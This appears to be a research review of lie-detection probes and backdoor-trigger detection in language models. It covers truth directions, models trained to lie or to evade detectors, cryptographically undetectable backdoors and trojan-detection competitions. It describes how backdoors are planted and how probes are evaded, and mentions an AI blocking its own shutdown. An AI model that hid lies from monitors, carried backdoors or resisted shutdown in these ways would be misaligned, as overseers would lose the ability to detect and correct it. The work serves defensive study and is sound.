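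| The direction tracks what the model believes, even after training that rewards passing the detector | use models known to lie, including some trained to evade the detector |

"Belief" is shorthand here for information that a model relies on across many tasks, whatever it says when someone asks.

### How easily a separating direction exists

A linear probe scores a statement by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. If the sum is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true. The list of weights is the direction. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token, so a probe on one layer has 4,096 weights to adjust.

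Suppose someone labels 4,000 statements true or false by tossing a coin, then looks for a probe that scores every "true" statement 1 and every "false" one −1. This means solving 4,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is possible as long as no statement's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. A computer can find a solution in seconds. The existence proof is constructive and the direction is easy to find, but it is useless as a lie detector because the labels were random.

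Thomas Cover published the general result in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of true/false labellings that a linear probe can separate perfectly is

C(p, N) = 2 × [ C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1) ]

where each C in the brackets is a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose that many items out of p − 1). For three points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. When p is no larger than N, it gives all 2^p. So with 4,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit every one of about 10^1204 labellings.

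The theorem also shows that a probe's perfect fit is little evidence that it will classify a new statement correctly. Adding a new statement makes 4,001 points, still fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so one perfect probe will classify it as true and another as false.

A perfect fit is stronger evidence of a truth direction when there are many more statements than dimensions. With 8,192 statements, a probe can fit exactly half of all labellings, and with 12,288 it can fit fewer than one in 10^300. Real activations may not be in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable in that case. But many experiments use fewer statements than dimensions, and in those a perfect score on the training statements is no evidence of a truth direction.

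### Held-out statements and control tasks

The standard remedy is to test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" for training and another 478 for testing. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss could fit all 1,116 training statements but would get only about half of the test statements right. Probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect on the test statements.

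Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the probes' accuracy depends on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real weights, all four probes reached 1.0, so their accuracy did depend on the model's training.

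A held-out test can still make a probe look better than it is if the same words appear in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes for parts of speech. In their control task, each word is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

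A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was so good at memorising that its high score on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends this check. To apply it to a truth probe, one could give every city a random label and test whether the probe predicts that label in new sentences about the same cities.

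These checks show that a probe detects something the model has learned, but not whether it detects truth. True sentences about cities, such as "Paris is in France", also pair closely associated words, so a probe that detects association would pass every test so far.

### The search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth direction without training the probe on statements labeled true or false. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey. For example, if the answer to a question is yes with probability 0.9, it should be no with probability 0.1.

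For each question, they wrote one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻), and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did likewise for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't simply read the last word. The probe turns each set of activations into a probability p that the text is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

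[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + [ min( p(x⁺), p(x⁻) ) ]²

The term on the left penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. Answering 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the other term penalises indecision. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 1 and 0 it is zero.

CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. It also resisted one kind of misleading prompt. When a list of wrong answers came before the question, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, the loss is also zero if the probe calls every true answer false and every false one true. Burns and colleagues chose which end of the direction meant "true" by taking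 whichever gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that one could in principle use statements joined by "and" instead.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero.

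This is only an existence result, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that the search will find one of them instead of truth. They needed experiments to show that. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

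In a more realistic version, the prompt described a film expert called Alice whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. Plots of the activations showed that information about the review was still present but less prominent. So a direction for the right answer apparently existed, but the search found a different one.

### Early evidence that the direction is real

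The evidence was better when researchers used labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models on simple statements, and the true and false statements formed separate groups. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

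They also ruled out one rival explanation, that the probes detect likely text. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on some sets where likely statements tend to be false.

They also shifted the activations of false statements along the direction and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives for true statements, with 0 for no change and 1 for a complete change. With one direction for the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones shifted the other way. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction for likely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, so a direction can strongly influence a model's verdicts on truth without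 being a direction for truth.

According to Marks and Tegmark, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not", and that truth is hard to tell apart from related properties such as being commonly believed. Training on statements together with their negations helped with the first problem. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't answer the second objection, because they used only uncontroversial statements, which are both true and commonly believed.

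### Where the direction stops working

Poulis and colleagues have since tested how far the direction generalizes, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each of the model's 32 layers and applied it to negated statements. From layer 4 the probe was nearly perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. It was wrong almost every time, as one would expect from a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

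An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1 to someone who knows that the probe's scores are reversed. But a user needs labelled examples of the new kind of statement to discover the reversal, and one who had checked the probe only on plain statements would have trusted it.

The researchers then tested harder statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about the answer, but the probe trained on the easier task missed most of it.

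A probe trained on single arithmetic operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred surprisingly well to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. But even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. The model may not work out the answers to these longer problems as it reads them. If so, it has no belief about them for a probe to detect.

The best direction also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the best direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. The four models Poulis and colleagues tested have 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

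### How such a direction can arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a text predictor would develop a truth direction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be marked as not having happened. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the next sentence.

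To test this, they trained very small models on sequences of two invented facts, each made up of a subject and an attribute. In 99 percent of sequences both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. A linear direction that separated true sequences from false ones appeared only after about 7,500 batches.

The model has memorised which attribute goes with each subject. Parts of the two representations cancel only when the text supplies that attribute, so false sequences leave a longer vector. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Later steps use that difference to make the next prediction more or less confident.

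Real language models are far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible route. They did find a matching effect in Llama 3 8B, where the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when a fact followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones.

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with the subject in the training text. If this account is right, a truth direction would classify a widespread misconception as true.

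### Detecting lies

A lie detector has to do more than separate true from false statements, because a false statement can be an honest mistake. Bao and colleagues used a truth probe to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, which raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent. Their figures imply that the probe rejected about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. That may be useful to someone who wants fewer errors, but it doesn't show whether the rejected wrong answers were lies or mistakes.

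In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one asking the model for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work for *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers.

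For some uses, the false alarms matter more than this correction. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the corrected probe flags 73 lies and 999 honest replies, so about 7 percent of its alarms are real. If it caught 96 percent of lies, as originally reported, about 9 percent would be real.

Such probes may also do worse on other lies. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies published in 2025, includes both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they learned in training. Cooney and colleagues report that, in its creators' tests, this type of probe was close to chance in many settings.

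Part of the difficulty is deciding which replies are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses data from Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule is sensible, but a probe trained on such examples may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. The study is designed to check for this by testing each probe on other types of lie.

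Probes can rely on a similar shortcut in role-play, by recognising the character a model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering as characters who reject well-known facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that recognising the character didn't help.

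Farquhar and colleagues had predicted this kind of confusion between a model's knowledge and a character's. It is debatable whether a model playing a conspiracy theorist is lying, because it may treat the false claim as true within the role. But a developer who wants to know what correct answer the model could have given needs a probe that ignores the role.

### Models trained to lie

Auditors worry most about lies that nobody asked the model to tell. Researchers imitate these by training a model to say something false, but this may not produce a lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still have the information that it is blue, may have changed its belief, or may only have learned a reflex. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector that finds no lie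 in them may be correct.

They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One of them believes every user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it writes the feminine *contente*. On tasks unlike those in training, the better of the two base models acted on its belief about gender in 78 percent of cases, which suggests that the belief is more than a learned response to the training tasks.

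The table compares how well three detectors work on these models and on lies that a prompt asked for. Each figure is a median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model answers (Goldowsky-Dill's probe) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
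| Activations when the model then answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of yes and no for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe in the top row still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary text, and that threshold was wrong for these lies. An auditor would need labelled examples of the lies to correct it, and wouldn't have them in a real audit.

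Cooney and colleagues also asked untrained models to keep the same secret about gender. The detectors in the top and bottom rows did poorly even then, so they apparently can't detect this type of lie. The probe that uses the follow-up question scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened it. A related method, which uses probes to detect backdoored behaviour, belongs with the search for triggers.

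Another AI model that read the reasoning did best, scoring 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Such a judge would be of little use on a model that didn't write down its reasoning.

The selection is hard to avoid. To prove that a detector missed a lie, researchers must show that the model believed something other than what it said, which already requires a way of detecting lies. Every test set therefore consists of lies that some method can already detect, and nobody can measure how well detectors work on the rest.

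None of the 13 models was trained against the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was, and that model learned to evade the probe. The paper recommends using its method as one signal among several. If a developer rewards a model for passing a lie detector, training can either make the model honest or move the information that reveals lying off the direction that the probe reads. That information could move to any of thousands of other directions, so the probe alone can't show which happened.

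### Statements that nobody can check

A lie detector would be most valuable for statements that people can't label as true or false. For example, an AI system might write a program too complicated for any person to review and say that the program has no security holes. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the general problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, as finding out what a capable system must know even when it has an incentive to conceal it.

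A model might have one direction for "this is true" and another for "a well-informed person would accept this". Because the labels come from well-informed people, the two directions give the same answer on every labelled statement, apart from occasional labelling mistakes. Held-out tests can't distinguish them, and neither could more labels of the same kind, because those labels also come from well-informed people. The directions give different answers about the program with the hidden flaw, and an engineer who had picked the wrong one would conclude that the program was safe.

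Burns hoped that a search without labels would avoid this. In a companion post to the paper on CCS, he argued that such methods scale better than methods that need human labels and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. But a well-informed person's opinions are also consistent. If such a person accepts a statement, they reject its negation, and if they accept "A and B", they accept A. A consistency rule strict enough to exclude bananas and sheds would still allow both the truth direction and the direction that tracks such a person's opinions.

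Researchers can use popular misconceptions to test whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion, because experts know the right answers. This test can't distinguish truth from expert opinion. Researchers could also record a probe's outputs on questions that will be settled later, such as forecasts or mathematical claims that a computer will eventually check. The eventual answers would provide labels that don't depend on what anyone believed when the outputs were recorded.

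A lie detector has to track what the model believes, but the labels used to test it record what is true. If a model believes a forecast that turns out to be wrong, a probe that reads this belief correctly will be scored as wrong. For questions about the model itself, such as whether it has a hidden goal, the only reliable labels come from goals that researchers planted.

### Whether more capable models solve the problem

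Optimists reply that these failures come from weak models. Bao and colleagues make this case against Levinstein and Herrmann, arguing that probes fail on negation when the model has no consistent truth direction. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The table shows how many topics the probes succeeded on.

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
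| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 |

The trend is encouraging, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. A direction chosen at random would pass that test on about three topics out of six, so the count of four is weak evidence by itself. A count of zero is unlikely to be chance, and suggests that the probes tended to score false statements above true ones, as in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied. The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layers 12 and 13, and Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12 of the same model, the direction that flips for negated statements is still about as strong as the one that doesn't.

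Cooney and colleagues ran a much broader test on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On prompted lies, all four of their detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is good evidence that the optimists are right about transfer, at least for lies that a prompt asks for. The detectors still weren't accurate enough for a safety case. On GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If its error rate was 9 percent on both lies and honest answers, it would flag about one in eleven truthful denials of a hidden goal as lies.

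Greater model capability did not help the detectors catch trained lies. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie have 27 billion parameters but come from a much newer generation than Llama 3.1 70B. The probe that had scored 0.85 on prompted lies performed close to chance on these models' trained lies. The experiment used only two closely related base models, so the result may not hold for others. Nobody has yet measured how detection of trained lies changes with capability.

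Scale also might not solve the problem of missing labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, which is why their truth directions cover more topics. But "what a well-informed person would accept" is also an abstract concept, so a more capable model should represent it better too. Both directions would become more consistent, and the labels would still not show which one a probe had found.

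Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be useful as one of several auditing tools, which they call the weak hope. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95 percent confidence, and they consider this far from achievable. An auditor can reasonably use a probe to choose which conversations to read first, because a false alarm then wastes only some reading time. Using a clean result as a reason to release a model is much riskier. To justify that use, developers would need to repeat the trained-lie tests on models across the whole range of capability, including models trained to get past the detector.

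## Judging whether a backdoor trigger can be found

A lie detector examines a model's internal representations while the model answers. A model with a backdoor may represent nothing suspicious until its trigger appears, so evaluators usually have to find the trigger to see the planted behaviour before release.

Suppose the trigger is three tokens in a row, picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32,000 years. Adding a fourth token would increase that to about 3.2 billion years.

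This assumes that a nearly correct guess looks the same as a wrong one. If the model reacted slightly to each correct token, evaluators could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 tests, or five minutes. The length of a trigger is therefore a poor guide to search time unless evaluators also know whether the model reacts to partly correct guesses.

### A trigger that evaluators cannot produce

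The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which there are no hints. It concerns adversarial training, where one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and developers then train the second model not to misbehave on those inputs.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Imagine a model that behaves well until its input contains those two primes, which it can recognise with a single multiplication. Evaluators could understand this rule fully and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone published the factors years later, the model would misbehave on any input that contained them.

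This trigger certainly exists, because RSA-2048 has factors. A variant is triggered by an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it, so evaluators who had read the rule couldn't be completely sure that the model was dangerous.

Evaluators who have the weights could try to change the model so that its check for the trigger always passes, then watch what it does. That would reveal the behaviour without the trigger. But a harmless model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would act, and a small change could turn those predictions into actions. The check might also be spread across the weights so that nobody can locate it.

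Christiano's example works even if nobody knows the trigger. An attacker could instead multiply two secret primes and build the product into a model, so that only they could activate the backdoor. Anyone who saw the trigger once could then copy it, but using digital signatures removes this weakness.

### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, for instance a change to the last digits of the loan amount.

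In one construction, the firm adds a signature check to the finished classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, it approves the loan regardless of what the original classifier would have decided. Without the secret key, no efficient method finds even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Each signature is valid for only one message, so seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make a new one.

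That remains true for an auditor who has the weights, but such an auditor might notice the signature check. The bank could then reject the classifier without seeing a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call this backdoor undetectable only in the black-box sense.

Their other construction hides the backdoor from auditors with white-box access too. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

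h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the lists of numbers gᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm uses the right data and algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It chooses a secret list of numbers k such that every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

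An auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these gᵢ from honestly generated ones. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the newer encryption also relies on lattice problems being hard. A similar construction for another type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

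| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What an auditor can't do | find an input that sets it off | distinguish the network from a clean one |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | the lattice or graph problem is hard |
| After seeing one trigger | still can't make another | can make any number, by subtracting to find k |

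Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems support the claim that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect under standard assumptions. Their stated conclusion is broader, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box version of the result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later work extends the result to any network, including language models, by scrambling the program with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that is still impractical.

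Collins and Cumberland built the attack for the simple networks with two standard Python libraries for scientific computing, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). The proof is not yet settled. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that three other researchers have found technical issues in the 2022 paper and that further work is needed to clarify the situation.

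### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank has some defences that don't depend on detection. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm, which would rule out the white-box construction. This works only if the bank knows which algorithm it wants. If it is also paying for the firm's expertise, it may have to let the firm choose the algorithm.

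The bank could also run the classifier on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This hides the trigger if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger change. Adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

A backdoor in a classifier can be made to survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at roughly the same size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change any of its weights. However, a buyer would probably notice that training had no effect, which would itself be a reason for suspicion.

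Aaronson considers a backdoor planted for a good purpose, a secret phrase that would shut down an AI system if it turned against people. Even if the system couldn't find the phrase in its own weights, it might wrap itself in code that blocks any shutdown command, or train a successor without the backdoor. People defending against a malicious backdoor can use the same kind of wrapper. If the planted behaviour is to insert a particular security flaw, a filter that removes such flaws from the output makes the backdoor useless, whether or not anyone finds the trigger.

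### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

Nobody can produce the factors of RSA-2048 today, but a monitor that knew the rule could recognise them in an input as easily as the model could. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task. Their defender doesn't have to find the trigger in advance and only has to flag it when it arrives. They define the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

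1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a class of functions that both sides know.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function and has to say which case it is.

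The defender can win half the time by guessing. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could make the two cases look the same. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, along with an input on which it answers 0. If the trigger is instead picked at random after the attacker has fixed f, then f almost always answers 0 on it. The attacker then has to make f* answer 1 on the trigger, and the defender can check for that.

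How well a defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. By Cover's formula, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can produce every labelling of 4,096 suitable points but not of any 4,097 points, so its VC dimension is 4,096.

For a class with VC dimension d, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

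max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means dε times some constant. The proof gives a strategy that wins with a probability of at least about 1 − 15dε. With d = 4,096 and ε at one in a million, that is 94 percent. If ε is one in 100 million, it is 99.94 percent. So a rarer backdoor is easier to flag, although it is harder to discover by testing before release.

The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, or 200,000 if ε is one in a million, and records the function's answers to them. The defender then uses only these answers to predict the function's answer to the input in question. At least four out of five samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so most predictions are based only on the clean function's answers. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

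The guarantee is much weaker for large models. If d were ten billion, a backdoor would have to affect fewer than one input in 300 billion for this strategy to be guaranteed to beat guessing. The general prediction method also takes exponential time, but a defender can use a faster method if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some fast algorithm can learn any function in it from examples.

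Some classes of model allow a defence that takes much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each test halves the share of inputs that remain, so a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 only about once in a million times. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker normally has to put the trigger on a very deep leaf. If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^40, a defender who flags every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more will miss fewer than one trigger in 1,000 and wrongly flag fewer than one normal input in 1,000. This check requires only the path that the input took through the tree.

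Christiano and colleagues prove that no such defence works for all small programs (formally, polynomial-size circuits), assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For each input, the clean function computes a bit that looks random to anyone without a secret key, and the attacker obfuscates the program so that nobody can extract the key. The backdoored version contains an altered key that works for every input except the trigger, where the attacker hard-codes the wrong bit. Even with the trigger in hand, the defender can't tell that the bit is wrong, because the program doesn't reveal the right one.

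Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense. They note that a defender with the undamaged key could easily spot the wrong bit, and suggest that access to the whole training process might help similarly.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it sees signs of training and badly when it doesn't. The positive theorem doesn't apply to that case, because it assumes an attacker who has to work with a randomly chosen trigger. Training a fresh copy of the model may not help either, because training is what produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model reached its answer, as the check on leaf depth does, but they have few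 examples.

### What an attacker can plant through training data

The attackers in these theorems control the weights or the random numbers used in training, but many real attackers could only slip some examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to reconstruct.

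To prove this, let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels m inputs according to V and runs a training program on them. Suppose the resulting model misbehaves on at least 95 percent of triggers and at most 5 percent of other inputs. Then anyone can classify inputs with at least 95 percent accuracy by running the model and seeing whether it misbehaves. Because the training program got its information about V only from the m labelled examples, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same program and get an equally good classifier.

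If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker can't install it by training a model on labelled examples. Having a secret key doesn't help, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the four models on new inputs. Chance is 0.5.

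| Trigger examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender succeeded and failed in the same cases, as the theorem predicts. Three published backdoors, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was never more than 0.02 lower.

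However, the models memorised many of the training examples for the hard rule, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on them. An attacker who can use a fixed list of triggers therefore doesn't need the model to learn a rule.

The theorem also assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggers. The rule "contains these three tokens" is trivial to learn from a few examples, but finding the first example by blind search could take 32,000 years. Kaneko acknowledges this problem and suggests that the first triggers could come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, though by the time of an incident the attacker may already have used the backdoor. A defender who has triggers and can recognise the bad behaviour hardly needs a reconstructed rule, since they could run each new input through the backdoored model in isolation and check for that behaviour, so the theorem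 is most useful as a limit on attackers.

Kaneko also sorts earlier work by how the backdoor gets into the model, which helps in judging how much a search could achieve.

| How the backdoor gets in | What can protect it from a defender with the weights |
|---|---|
| labels in the training data | only the difficulty of getting the first triggers |
| tampered random numbers | the network looks clean |
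| weights written directly | a cryptographic check that the defender can see but not satisfy |
| free choice of the whole function | obfuscation, even after the trigger arrives |

A company that trains its own model on web text mainly has to worry about the top row. Someone who downloads finished weights from a stranger can't rule out the other rows. The proof doesn't completely cover even the company's case, because it leaves out attackers who craft the training inputs themselves to fit a secret key.

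### What searches have recovered

Two public competitions tested how well people could find planted triggers in language models. In one, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers gave entrants a backdoored model and a list of harmful outputs, and asked for the triggers that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 means recovering every planted trigger. Sampling ordinary sentences that resembled the example triggers did about as well. Entrants found it much easier to find other strings that produced the same harmful outputs.

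Those other strings prove that some input makes the model produce the output. They are poor evidence of a backdoor, because a strong enough search can force many outputs from a clean model too. An auditor should run the same search on a comparable model that nobody has tampered with. If finding such a string takes as much effort there, the string may be an ordinary jailbreak.

In the 2024 competition, entrants received five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with its own secret phrase that switched off the safety training. Several teams made progress by comparing the five models. Training on a phrase changes the numbers that represent its tokens, so tokens whose numbers differed by an unusual amount between the models were likely to be part of a trigger. An auditor with only one model can't make this comparison, but could compare that model with the original open-weight model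 if they have it.

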